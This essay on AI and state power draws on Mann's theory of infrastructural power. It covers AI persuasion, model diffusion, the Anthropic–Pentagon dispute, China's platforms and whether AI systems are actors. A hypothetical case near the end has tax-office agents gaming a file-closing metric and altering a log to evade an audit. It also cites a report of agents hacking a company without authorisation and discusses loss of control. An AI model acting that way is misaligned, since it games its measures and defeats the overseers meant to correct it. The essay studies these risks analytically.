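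A state can sometimes require people to talk to an AI. It could put a persuasive AI tutor in every school, or make benefit claimants talk to a chatbot before they get their money. Neither study tested compulsory conversations. People might resent them and stop listening, but the experiments give no particular reason to be confident of that.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence so far that AI systems are persuading people in the real world, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can now use them. This is weaker evidence than the field experiment, because a small effect spread over a whole election would be hard to detect. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, adds that persuasion, unlike manipulation, gives people reasons that they can inspect and reject. That seems to offer little protection if they can't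 tell which of 37 claims are false.

None of these experiments tried to persuade people to accept a serious loss. Someone who has agreed that pensions should be lower will reconsider when the smaller payment arrives, and a soldier ordered to fire on a crowd has stronger reasons to resist persuasion than a volunteer answering questions about policy. Persuasion might help a ruler win a close referendum, but it is a poor substitute for paying the army. Opponents of the government can also use persuasive AI, unless the government controls which positions the models will argue for.

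## Whether the state, companies or citizens gain most from AI

A government's opponents can use AI against it only if they can get the technology on terms the government doesn't set. Mann's history gives some reason to expect they will get it. States in agrarian societies kept losing control of the techniques they developed, in what he described as a cycle.

### Mann's cycle

The cycle begins when a state or a private group develops a technique for organising people. Then the other side adopts it. Statistics, for example, began as information about the state, as the name suggests, and later became a tool of large companies. A society with more of these techniques is richer and more complicated. It also has new problems that need central coordination, so the state grows again.

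Mann gives late medieval Europe as an example of that last step. From the thirteenth century, armies that coordinated infantry, cavalry and artillery gradually replaced feudal levies, and eventually only territorial states could raise the money and supplies for them. Merchants and landowners wanted military protection abroad and courts that could handle complicated property disputes. Prince-bishops and leagues of towns lost power to the states that could provide both. Some kings tried to turn their new reach into absolute rule, but Mann thinks they failed in the long run because the same infrastructure had also made property owners better organised.

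The internet has gone through a similar change in under sixty years. *State Platform Capitalism* (Rolf and Schindler, 2025) recounts that the US government privatised a network that had grown out of its own defence research. The firms that took it over became very large, and the US and Chinese governments now use such firms to extend their power abroad. In return, the firms get contracts, subsidies and protection from foreign regulators.

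### Copying and carrying off

The agrarian states Mann describes lost control of their resources in two ways. Rivals copied their techniques, and their own officials turned land and office into private property. A state could still use a technique that others had copied, as Near Eastern kings could with writing after Phoenician traders had learned it. But when officials made land or office their own, the state lost it. If a king lent 30 of his 100 estates to officers who then left them to their sons, he kept only 70 and had 30 families to bargain with.

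Officials will take less for themselves as AI replaces them, because software doesn't acquire estates. But copying is easier than ever because a model is a file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a phone. An employee with the right access could walk out with a complete copy, although running it would take a server costing hundreds of thousands of dollars. A rival can also ask a model many questions and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of the Chinese company DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models.

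Copying a state's AI model does not give someone the state's records. Someone who stole the tax office's software would have a capable assistant, but no tax returns and no authority to collect taxes. Writing spread in the same limited way, because traders who learned the script did not get the temple's tablets.

Carrying off may also survive in another form. A king who granted land to an officer in exchange for service found it hard to take back once he could not replace the officer. A contractor that manages a government's data can reach a similar position. Gane and Burrows (2026), in *Sociology and the Politics of AI*, point to the American data company Palantir. Its contract with Britain's National Health Service was worth £330 million at first and potentially £500 million according to later reports, and it has a $30 million contract to build a platform for US immigration enforcement.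 They argue that public bodies install such systems, come to depend on them, and only then face questions about democratic oversight. This is plausible, but their commentary is mainly about the ideas behind the industry and doesn't test how hard either contract would be to end. A contract, unlike an estate, has an end date, but a hospital whose staff know only one company's software may still find it hard to switch.

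### How far AI has spread

Writing took about two thousand years to spread from temple scribes to village traders, while capable AI spreads in months. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about a year, and in 2025 it put the average gap at about three months. The best open-weight models now come from China and are still some months behind the best closed ones, but American companies release open-weight models too. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, December 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks in Amazon's coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 per cent.

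A lag in time implies a gap in ability. If the length of task that models can do doubles every *d* months, and open models trail by *L* months, then:

best model's task length / open model's task length = 2^(*L*/*d*)

In METR's measurements, the length of tasks that AI models can do has recently doubled roughly every four months. At that rate, if the best open model is six months behind the best model, the best model can do tasks about 2.8 times as long. For example, when the best model can do tasks that take a person 24 hours, the best open one can do tasks that take about 8.5 hours. A year later the figures would be 192 and 68 hours, with the same ratio.

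Whether that ratio matters depends on the task. If an appeal against a benefits decision takes a lawyer a day, the open model will soon be able to write it, and the claimant gains nothing more from a model that can do a month's work. But some tasks are contests, such as finding a flaw in a computer system before its owner does, and the better model may win every time. Diffusion therefore helps citizens more with tasks that need a fixed level of competence than with tasks that pit them against someone with a better system. The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the gap between the best models and those anyone can download is wider than it appears in public comparisons.

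More than a billion people use AI, mostly through companies' chatbots. Using a fairly good model costs little. Artificial Analysis gives Meta's Muse Ember 36 points on its intelligence index and the larger Muse Wonder 44, but Ember costs about a fiftieth as much per task (*Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36...*, November 2026). Developing the strongest models costs far more. Anthropic has about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, November 2026). Few governments, and no trade unions or churches, could match that.

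| How someone gets AI | Who can take it away | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot account | The company, or a government that can give it orders | The company's terms |
| Negotiated contract | The supplier, within the terms of the contract | What the supplier will agree to |
| Open-weight model | Nobody, once it is downloaded | Computers to run it; usually months behind |
| Training one's own | Nobody, though a foreign government can block new chips | Cost |

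Most citizens are in the top row and most governments in the second. AI lets a citizen do far more than before, but it usually runs on a company's computers.

Governments also try to influence which models spread. American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap and easy to adapt. Two House committee chairmen want to bar such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026). That would reduce their use, but governments cannot recall the copies people already have.

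### A state that rents its reach

In Mann's cycle, a state first controls something and then loses control of it. He did not foresee a modern state that depends from the start on tools owned by a few companies. The closest case in his article is the feudal king, who governed through his magnates and towns.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 65 per cent of the world's cloud computing market in 2024, according to Bosoer's *Between retreat and return*. Governments increasingly rely on these companies for digital infrastructure, and sometimes for running public services. In the 1990s the international relations scholar Susan Strange observed that companies kept what amounted to embassies in Brussels and Washington. Governments now send diplomats to technology companies too. Denmark appointed a technology ambassador in 2017, and the European Union's diplomatic service opened an office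 in San Francisco in 2022. Bosoer nevertheless sees no clear sign that the state is retreating, because governments that notice their dependence try to reduce it. The United States is one of the few that don't, probably because most of the companies are American.

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* is harsher, arguing that a state that governs with algorithms while depending on private computers, data and networks has "secured neither legitimacy nor ability". That seems too strong. The government of Andhra Pradesh relied on bank employees to deliver its Smartcard payments, and it plainly became better at getting money to villagers. But a state keeps such ability only while its supplier cooperates. Engelsberg Ideas' *Infrastructure power* gives the example of Elon Musk, whose control over critical networks lets him affect how, and sometimes whether, Ukrainian forces strike back at Russian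 troops.

A supplier with such a veto is still not a state. Mann noted that feudal manors became "mini-states" when weak kings let them administer justice and raise troops, but no AI company runs courts or collects taxes.

### Claude, Maven and the Pentagon

The best-documented conflict between a government and an AI supplier began over two clauses in Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon. Anthropic signed the $200 million agreement in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept bans on using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

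Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises a court's account of the dispute. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree to the term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

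On 28 February, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reported that Maven, a targeting system from Palantir, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven was reportedly running Claude at the time, a model that the Pentagon was about to declare a risk.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and AI's role in it is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played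 in the strike (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, The Next Web, June 2026).

Amodei's uncertainty suggests a weakness in suppliers' power. A company can't enforce a ban on autonomous weapons if it doesn't know what its customer is doing, and a military at war has good reasons not to tell it. Anthropic had leverage when it negotiated the contract but apparently much less once Claude was inside a classified system.

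Maven extends military power more than infrastructural power, since armies can punish people much further away than governments can rule them. Mann's example was the Falklands, where Britain could defeat Argentina, and do so again if necessary, but could not give the islands a political future. Similarly, striking 1,000 targets in Iran did not enable the United States to govern any of the country. The Pentagon carried out the strikes with tools that two private companies supplied.

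The government had twice designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the courts ruled differently on the two designations. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck one down as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Under her ruling, the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but it could not order other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or forbid military contractors to do unrelated business with the company (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on procurement security. The government usually applies this label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile states (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).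 Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

The democratic case for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and nobody gave a supplier the power to decide which lawful operations an army may carry out. The argument for Anthropic is that "lawful" permits a great deal when legislation is behind the technology, as it is with live facial recognition in Britain. Mann's definition of despotic power, as power exercised without routine negotiation with civil society, also supports Anthropic. Bargaining with a supplier is a form of that negotiation, so a government increases its despotic power when it punishes suppliers for saying no.

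But refusal by a supplier is a weak check even if the courts protect it, because the government needs only one company to say yes. If there are *k* suppliers and each refuses with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

chance that every supplier refuses = *p*^*k*

If a government can ask four suppliers, and each is independently as likely to refuse as to agree, all four will refuse about 6 per cent of the time. By contrast, a single refusal may be enough to stop an order that has to pass through a chain of officials. Companies can't withdraw an open-weight model once they have released it. The diffusion of AI therefore frees governments, as well as citizens, from the companies' terms.

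### China's bargain with Alibaba and Tencent

China's government also governs through companies' products. The health codes used to confine people to their homes during the pandemic ran largely on apps from Tencent and from Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, because nearly everyone already had those apps. To reach as many people with its own app, a ministry would have had to persuade more than a billion people to install it.

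The companies had little protection when they displeased the government. In October 2020 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Days later the authorities halted Ant's share sale, which would have been the largest in history, and in 2021 they fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion for abusing its market position. Alibaba did not contest the fine, whereas Anthropic sued the Pentagon and won one of its two cases.

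Rolf and Schindler think such quarrels matter less than the interest the two sides share. Chinese platform companies want foreign customers, the state wants influence abroad, and Alibaba and Tencent are increasingly important sellers of cloud computing. Ma's quarrel with the government was serious, but what followed fits their argument. The government could humble Alibaba at will, but it still needed what the company built. In February 2025, with the economy weak and AI a national priority, Xi Jinping invited Ma to a televised meeting with entrepreneurs.

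Alibaba has also released the weights of many of its AI models. The company could not resist its own government, but neither it nor Beijing can take these models back from foreigners who have downloaded them.

### The narrow corridor

If AI strengthens the state and society together, liberty may survive the change. That is the hope behind Acemoglu and Robinson's narrow corridor. In their account, a state that is too weak for its society cannot keep order or provide services, and they call it an absent Leviathan. A state that is too strong for its society becomes a despotic one. In the corridor between them, each side grows to keep up with the other. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the chess piece in Lewis Carroll who has to run to stay in the same place. (Mann's head-chopping Red Queen would live outside the corridor.)

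Bullock and colleagues think artificial general intelligence could upset the balance between state and society in either direction, leaving the state too powerful or too weak. One danger is that monitoring becomes so easy that officials can enforce every rule. Many laws are tolerable only because officials don't enforce them fully. Human drivers often roll through a stop sign when the junction is empty, and Tesla's software learned the habit from them. In 2022 the US road safety regulator made Tesla remove it, because there was no doubt that the software was rolling through stop signs. Bullock and colleagues observe that people would find the same strictness draconian if it were applied to them. They also see an advantage in automatic enforcement, which could expose bad laws that have survived only through leniency.

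The opposite danger arises if AI reaches private groups faster than it reaches governments. People could use it to create false identities or financial arrangements too intricate for an official to follow, and billions of AI agents could generate more activity than any office can inspect. The state would use AI to work out what was happening, in what Bullock and colleagues call a "legibility arms race". If the state lost, groups would find it easier to disrupt elections or organise an insurgency.

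Bullock and colleagues cite industrialisation as a precedent for society gaining power. Research suggests that large manufacturing workforces made mass protest easier to organise and harder to suppress. Democracies adapted by introducing social security and formal collective bargaining. For AI, Bullock and colleagues recommend technologies that protect privacy, human oversight inside agencies, and competition law that accounts for concentrated markets.

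The corridor model weighs the state against society, but AI involves at least three parties, since companies and citizens can have different interests. Companies belong to civil society on Mann's definition, so a richer Amazon counts as a stronger society even if Amazon's customers have less say. A government could then be too weak to bargain with its cloud supplier, yet too strong for a benefits claimant to resist when it uses that supplier's software to stop their payments. On a chart of state and society, this weakness and this strength might cancel out and leave the country inside the corridor.

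*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* offers some evidence about what has changed the balance between state and society in the past. In its scores, Britain stays inside the corridor as state and society grow together, and the United States ends inside it with a slightly stronger state. China leaves after 1949 and Iran after 1979. Both exits follow revolutions rather than inventions, which fits the amplifier reading. But the language models that produced the scores were presumably trained on text that includes Acemoglu and Robinson's argument, so it is not surprising that the scores match it.

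### Whether Mann's concept needs revising

Some scholars think Mann's vocabulary is no longer adequate to describe the state's dependence on companies. *Infrastructural Power and the State in the Age of Geoeconomic Competition* (2026), an article in the European Journal of Social Theory, says his concept is influential but needs to be re-evaluated.

Stokols and Kollar developed the idea of "extended state infrastructural power" from fieldwork in Thailand and Taiwan between 2021 and 2023. A state exercises this power by negotiating with firms whose networks cross its borders. Their main example in Taiwan is TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips and so gives Taiwan a central place in the rivalry between the United States and China. In Thailand, the conglomerate CP Group used its Chinese connections to act as a go-between for the Thai and Chinese governments, which helped it win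 state infrastructure contracts. The coalitions between officials and firms were often improvised, and each side had its own interests.

Mann's idea of power "through" society already covers employers who deduct tax from wages, so the state's use of private firms is not new. But an employer's payroll is inside the country and under its laws, whereas a firm like TSMC can build its next factory abroad. "Extended" power is a useful label for state reach that depends on suppliers that could go elsewhere. It still fits Mann's definition, because the state does carry out its decisions, but any measure of this power should also consider how much the state could do if its main suppliers left.

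States do not have to accept this dependence. *Infrastructural power* (Ortiz Freuler, 2025) distinguishes six strategies by which governments assert control over the internet through its physical and technical architecture. Cables and data centres inside a country give its government leverage.

### What governments can compel

The strongest reply to worries about a state relying on companies for its reach is that the companies are subject to its laws. Anthropic and Palantir have no soldiers, whereas feudal magnates did, which made it hard for a king to dismiss them. In 2024 the US Congress passed a law requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban in the United States, and the Defense Production Act lets a president make companies put the government's orders first. The Pentagon used its position as a customer to act against Anthropic, without needing either law.

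Governments can also take over infrastructure. Britain's Post Office took control of the country's private telegraph companies in 1870, and the US government ran the telephone and telegraph systems for a year from 1918. But this power has limits in a democracy. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made him return them because Congress had not authorised the seizure. Whether a government may take over an AI company therefore depends partly on the government's despotic power, and not on how good the company's models are.

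Taking over an AI company would also be harder than taking over a telegraph network. Telegraph lines worked much as before under new management, but an AI model soon falls behind unless researchers keep improving it, and those researchers could resign after a takeover.

These difficulties would probably not stop the United States or China in an emergency. Both have the companies, the data centres and a large market that the companies depend on. These two states are likely to gain more from AI than anyone else, while the companies gain wealth at home and leverage abroad. Citizens gain much practical help but are the easiest to cut off, unless they run open-weight models themselves. Most governments are closer to the citizens' position than to Washington's. Denmark, for example, can send an ambassador to the companies in California but has no power to nationalise them.

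## Whether AI systems are instruments of the state or actors in their own right

Governments, companies and citizens compete over AI because each expects it to do what its user wants. The amplifier reading depends on the same expectation. When Mann defined infrastructural power as the capacity to carry out political decisions, he assumed that somebody had already made them. An amplifier doesn't choose what it amplifies, so the comparison is wrong if an AI system that carries out a government's decisions also shapes them, or does something else instead.

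### The premise about who decides

Mann accepted that officials decide who gets a benefit and sometimes who counts as a citizen, but he thought they had little power to change the fundamental rules unless a formidable social movement backed them. A clerk can refuse someone a pension but can't abolish pensions. So the amplifier reading is compatible with officials, or machines, having a good deal of discretion. Its unstated premise is that whoever or whatever carries out the state's decisions does not set the state's goals or change its basic rules.

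If that premise is false, Mann's table doesn't cover the result. Suppose a ministry's software gradually moves money from disability benefits to job training because this improves the metric it was designed to improve. Neither the minister nor any group outside the state wanted the change. The ministry may now reach more people, which looks like a gain in infrastructural power. But the minister is no more independent of parliament than she was, and voters have no more control over the spending than she does. Both of Mann's dimensions describe a relationship between the state elite and civil society, but neither the elite nor civil society made this decision.

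### AI as a fourth actor

In *The Digital Gorilla*, M. Alejandra Parra-Orlandoni, Roxanne Schnyder and Christopher Mallet, all at Harvard, argue that some AI systems are a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They say the printing press, electricity and the internet mostly amplified the power of people and organisations that already existed, whereas some AI systems wield power themselves. They argue that regulators have fallen into an "analogy trap", treating AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure because governments already have rules for those.

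Their claim is about what AI systems do, and they leave open whether any system is conscious or deserves moral consideration. They compare AI systems to companies. Nobody thinks a company has a mind, but courts let companies own property, sign contracts and sue because people were already bargaining with them and needed someone to hold responsible.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues count something as an actor if it meets three conditions:

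- Other actors have to organise their behaviour around what it does.
- They treat its outputs as decisions or actions that require a response.
- They cannot easily bypass or override it.

An AI system has a single point from which decisions come, since it has definite boundaries and produces particular outputs that people can contest. People act on these outputs, as when a bank freezes an account after a fraud alert or drivers change route to follow their navigation software. A market doesn't qualify as an actor in its own right because its decisions don't come from a single point.

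These conditions are too easy to meet. Drivers organise their behaviour around a traffic light, treat red as an instruction and can't easily override it, but the light is plainly a tool of the highway authority. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues could exclude traffic lights by pointing to four further qualities they expect of an AI actor: it combines information from many sources, has value judgments built into it, works in ways that even its designers can't fully explain, and is hard to remove once an organisation depends on it. But these qualities don't show that a system is independent of its owner.

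Whether a system meets the conditions also depends on whose position one considers. In 2020, after the pandemic had stopped school exams, the British government used an algorithm to assign A-level grades, which universities use to select students. It marked down many students from disadvantaged schools. After a public outcry, ministers dropped it within days and used teachers' assessments instead. *The Digital Gorilla* cites this as a case of an algorithm damaging the legitimacy of the government that relied on it. But the case also shows that ministers could switch off a system that students could not escape. The three conditions measure how much people depend on a system, and people can depend completely on a system that ministers still control.

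### Effective control

In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, focuses on control. He uses the title phrase for automated systems through which someone exercises power over us by determining what we can know, what we can have and what our options are. He mostly describes these systems as multiplying the power of the people who run them, which agrees with the amplifier reading. A lender that can remotely disable a car after a missed payment has more power over the borrower than one that has to send a debt collector.

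Lazar also allows that an AI system might itself hold power. On his account, *A* very likely has power over *B* if *A* can substantially affect *B*, could have done otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. Software that applies preset rules is a tool, and the people who installed it hold the power. But if a system's behaviour comes from its own learning, and it works too fast and at too large a scale for anyone to control effectively, the system itself may be exercising power. Like Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, Lazar does not think this requires consciousness.

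He considers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear cases of systems that exercise power over their users. This is less obvious than he suggests, because the companies can retrain or withdraw them. A company has good control over how its model tends to answer but much less over any particular answer. "Effective control" could mean either, and whether the chatbot itself exercises power depends on which is meant. Similarly, a minister can define her officials' duties but reads few of their letters.

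*Algorithmic A-Legality*, by the legal scholar Scott Veitch, goes much further than Lazar. Veitch argues that AI bypasses the state, and he bases this on a distinction between illegal and "a-legal" conduct. A court can decide whether a company broke the law by copying books to train a model. But Veitch thinks that what an autonomous system does on its own is a-legal, meaning neither legal nor illegal, because the system is not a legal person and no penalty can influence it. He compares applying the law to such a system to reading a criminal statute to a horse.

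But the law can deal with horses even though they don't understand it. If a horse tramples a neighbour's crops, a court can make the owner pay, which gives owners a reason to mend their fences. This works as long as the horse has an owner whom the court can find and who could have kept it in. Veitch's argument is therefore much stronger for AI agents that nobody owns or can stop than for AI in general, and most of the AI that governments use has an obvious owner.

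### Three cases

A benefits calculator is the simplest kind of automated authority. Suppose it works out a monthly payment like this, but never pays less than zero or more than the maximum award:

payment = maximum award − 0.55 × (earnings − allowance)

With a maximum award of £900 and an allowance of £400, someone who earns £1,200 a month gets £460. The claimant can't avoid the result, so the calculator arguably meets all three conditions set by Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues. It fails Lazar's test because it could not have produced any other figure.

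The people who write such a program can still make policy without meaning to. If a weekend makes the claimant's payday earlier, she may receive two months' wages in one assessment period and none in the next. Under the formula, she then gets no benefit for the first period and £900 for the second. This happened to people on Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, and four single mothers took the government to court. Although the calculator had followed its rules correctly, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that the government had acted irrationally by making no exception for them.

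The second case is a model that drafts the options a minister chooses from. She wants to shorten hospital waiting lists, and her office asks the model for three proposals. If ten policies would work and the model chose three at random, there would be a 30 per cent chance that they included the one she would have preferred. A good model would do much better, but she still wouldn't know what it had left out. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe this sort of influence when they write that AI can structure choices even where a person formally has the last word.

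Advisers have always been able to influence decisions by choosing which options to present. Henry Kissinger joked that officials would offer a president the choice of nuclear war, present policy or surrender. A president who recognises the trick can ask somebody else. A minister who gets her options from an AI model can too, unless the people she asks use the same model. If every department relies on a model that tends to leave out proposals that need new legislation, the government may pass fewer laws without anyone having decided that it should.

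The model may also change what the minister wants. Lazar cites research by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, who found that writing with the help of an opinionated language model shifts people's opinions. A model can also extend a government's goals to matters its leaders never considered. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi imagine an official asking how "dual circulation", China's strategy of relying more on domestic demand while still trading abroad, applies to makers of ball bearings. A model could give a detailed and plausible answer even if no senior official had ever written one, and if the factories followed it, the model would in effect have made industrial policy on a small scale.

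Lazar's test doesn't clearly settle this case. If the supplier trained the model to favour certain policies, the supplier has the power. If the bias came from the training text and nobody intended it, the model's advice still steers the minister, though no person is using it to do so. The premise that somebody else decides holds in this case only if she has advice that doesn't come from the model.

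In the third case, a group of AI agents pursues a goal that nobody set. In a hypothetical example, a tax office uses 500 agents to clear a backlog of disputed bills and measures their progress by the number of files they close. One agent discovers that marking a taxpayer's address as out of date closes the file automatically. It records this in a shared log, and the others copy the method. When an auditor's program starts reopening the files, some of the agents alter the log so that the program skips them, although nobody asked them to evade an audit. Broadly similar coordination has already occurred outside government. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents had worked together without authorisation to hack another company.

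| Case | Could the system have done otherwise? | Who has effective control? | Does somebody else still decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits calculator | No | Whoever writes the rules and the code | Yes |
| Model that drafts a minister's options | Yes | The minister, her office and the supplier, each in part | Only if the minister has independent advice |
| Agents in the tax office | Yes | Nobody, until someone notices | No |

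Legislators have begun to define cases like the third. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quote a US Senate bill that defines "loss of control" to include an AI system pursuing goals its designers or operators did not intend, changing safety constraints without authorisation, or subverting oversight. The tax office's agents would fit all three descriptions. But the bill also covers any system that operates beyond its intended scope, which an ordinary software fault could cause, so a system can meet the definition without being an actor.

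Stix and colleagues classify such events by how severe they are and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, as when the tax office's staff can restore the files from a backup. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and can be contained, but only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. For Mann's theory, how long the agents escape control may matter more than how much damage they do, because a minister who regains control of her office the next morning still runs it.

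### The comparison with human officials

Defenders of the amplifier reading can reasonably reply that human officials also close files to meet targets, and that some hide it from auditors. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the "principal-agent problem", which arises when the people who carry out a task want something different from those who set it, and calls it endemic in bureaucracies. It cites the economist William Niskanen, who argued that nobody can assume officials act purely in the public interest. Political theorists still treat a tax office whose staff pursue their own interests as an imperfect part of the state rather than a separate power in society, and they could treat AI agents the same way.

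Farrell and Shalizi would add that talk of AI as an actor repeats an old mistake. They point out that people have long described bureaucracies, nations and markets as if these were intelligent beings with plans of their own. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), written with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans, they argue that the same habit misleads people about AI, and they call the discussion of large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived".

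That claim dates from March 2025, before AI agents could work for many hours without supervision. Even if it is still right, it supports the amplifier reading less than it seems to. A bureaucracy has no mind, but it can still frustrate a minister and produce results that nobody in it wanted. If AI resembles a bureaucracy, it can do the same. So even if AI has no intentions, it doesn't follow that somebody else is making the decisions.

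The comparison with officials works well for discretion, which some supporters of AI in government hope to eliminate. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay quotes the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, who wrote in 2025 that an executive's orders lose fidelity at each level of management, and that millions of AI agents will instead obey at once. Farrell and Shalizi reply that orders are seldom complete enough to obey in this way. They take an example from the social scientist Herbert Simon and his co-authors. The Work Projects Administration, a US job-creation agency of the 1930s, was supposed both to revive the economy and to help the unemployed immediately. A project that did more for one goal could do less for the other, and there was no formula for weighing them, so people at every level had to decide the trade-off as they went along.

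An AI agent in the same job would also have to settle it. It would be using the kind of discretion that officials have always used, and this alone would not make it a new actor. The more serious differences are in how a government limits discretion.

Governments control officials partly through rewards and punishments. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that bureaucracy needs staff who can bear responsibility for what they do, and that holding them accountable works only if they respond to reward and punishment. Dictatorships rely heavily on fear and on loyalty to the nation or the party. Veitch thinks neither will work on an AI agent, because it can only simulate loyalty and nobody can put it in prison.

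A government can have a model retrained, but it has no comparable way to change an official's character. It has to know that something is wrong before it can correct the model, however, whereas an official who fears dismissal may behave well even when nobody is checking. Officials also have familiar interests, such as promotion, a larger budget or a quiet life, and most of them depend on the state for their salaries and pensions, so an auditor knows roughly what to look for. It is much harder to guess what a group of AI agents might be trying to achieve if their goal emerged from training.

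The speed of AI agents makes them harder to oversee. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025) observes that public bodies usually oversee AI through occasional approvals, and hypothesises that this only partly suits AI agents. If a caseworker settles 20 cases a day and a supervisor reviews the work every 20 working days, a repeated mistake can affect 400 cases before anyone looks. An agent that settles 5,000 cases a day could repeat a mistake 100,000 times in the same period. The office could use another AI system to check every case as it happens, which would help a great deal unless that system had the same fault.

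Copies of one model are likely to have the same fault. Suppose that 100 officials share a caseload equally and that each has a 5 per cent chance of misreading a new rule. On average, 5 per cent of cases go wrong. The same average applies if 100 copies of a model replace them and the model has a 5 per cent chance of misreading the rule. The difference is in how far the result can stray from the average:

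standard deviation = √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of officials or copies, *p* is the chance that any one of them misreads the rule, and *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes, from 0 if the mistakes are independent to 1 if they are always the same. The standard deviation is about 2 percentage points for the officials (*ρ* = 0), so usually between 1 and 9 per cent of cases go wrong. It is about 22 points for the copies (*ρ* = 1), because all the cases go wrong one time in twenty and none do the rest of the time.

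Shared mistakes are also harder to notice. If five officials out of 100 misread a rule, more of their decisions will fail on appeal than their colleagues' do, and a manager may ask why. With identical copies of an AI system, the manager has no such difference to notice. But a single correction fixes every copy, whereas the manager would have to find and retrain all five officials.

Lazar's real example of one choice spreading in this way is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, which American courts in several jurisdictions have used when deciding on bail. Its maker had to choose between different ideas of what makes a prediction fair, and that choice affected thousands of cases. Previously, nobody could have influenced bail decisions in so many places without going through legislatures and courts. Here a company made the choice, so the program was still somebody's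 instrument. If a model had picked up the same preference from its training data, the preference would have affected just as many defendants, but nobody would have chosen it.

### Actors without an organisation

Even if the tax office's agents are actors, that does not make them a source of power in Mann's sense, which requires a lasting organisation with a reach of its own. Many actors have power without being a source of it. Grigori Rasputin influenced the appointment of Russian ministers through his hold over the imperial family, but he had no organisation, and his influence ended when a group of nobles murdered him in 1916. An AI adviser that a president came to rely on could be influential in the same way, and would lose its influence when the president stopped consulting it.

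*The Digital Gorilla* nearly concedes this. In its account of legitimacy, AI borrows all its authority from the people and institutions that use it, and cannot restore that authority if they withdraw it. It does argue that AI lasts, because organisations rebuild their procedures around a system and then find it easier to update than to replace. But ordinary software often lasts in the same way. The US Internal Revenue Service kept taxpayers' accounts for more than half a century on a system designed in the 1960s, and nobody thought that made the system an actor in its own right.

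The "machine sovereignty" that Veitch discusses would be a better candidate. He takes the term from Botao Hu and colleagues, who use it for AI agents that run on blockchains, shared digital records that no single company controls. Such agents could hold money and pay for computing power without a bank or an employer. If they also recruited people or other agents and kept working together as individual members dropped out, they would have most of what Mann looks for in an organisation. Veitch writes as if a rival to the state were already emerging, but his evidence is mainly about what the technology allows, and an agent that can pay its own expenses is still far from being an organisation like a church or an army.

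Mann's theory does not rule out such a development. In his account of despotism, groups that give resources to a central organisation can lose control of it. This happens partly because an organisation that has to respond quickly concentrates decisions in a few hands and tends to keep the same people in office.

A ministry that put AI agents in charge of emergency payments because no committee could work fast enough would run a similar risk. It could take back control more easily if the agents had no funds of their own, could not start new copies without permission, and kept no shared records that its staff could not read.
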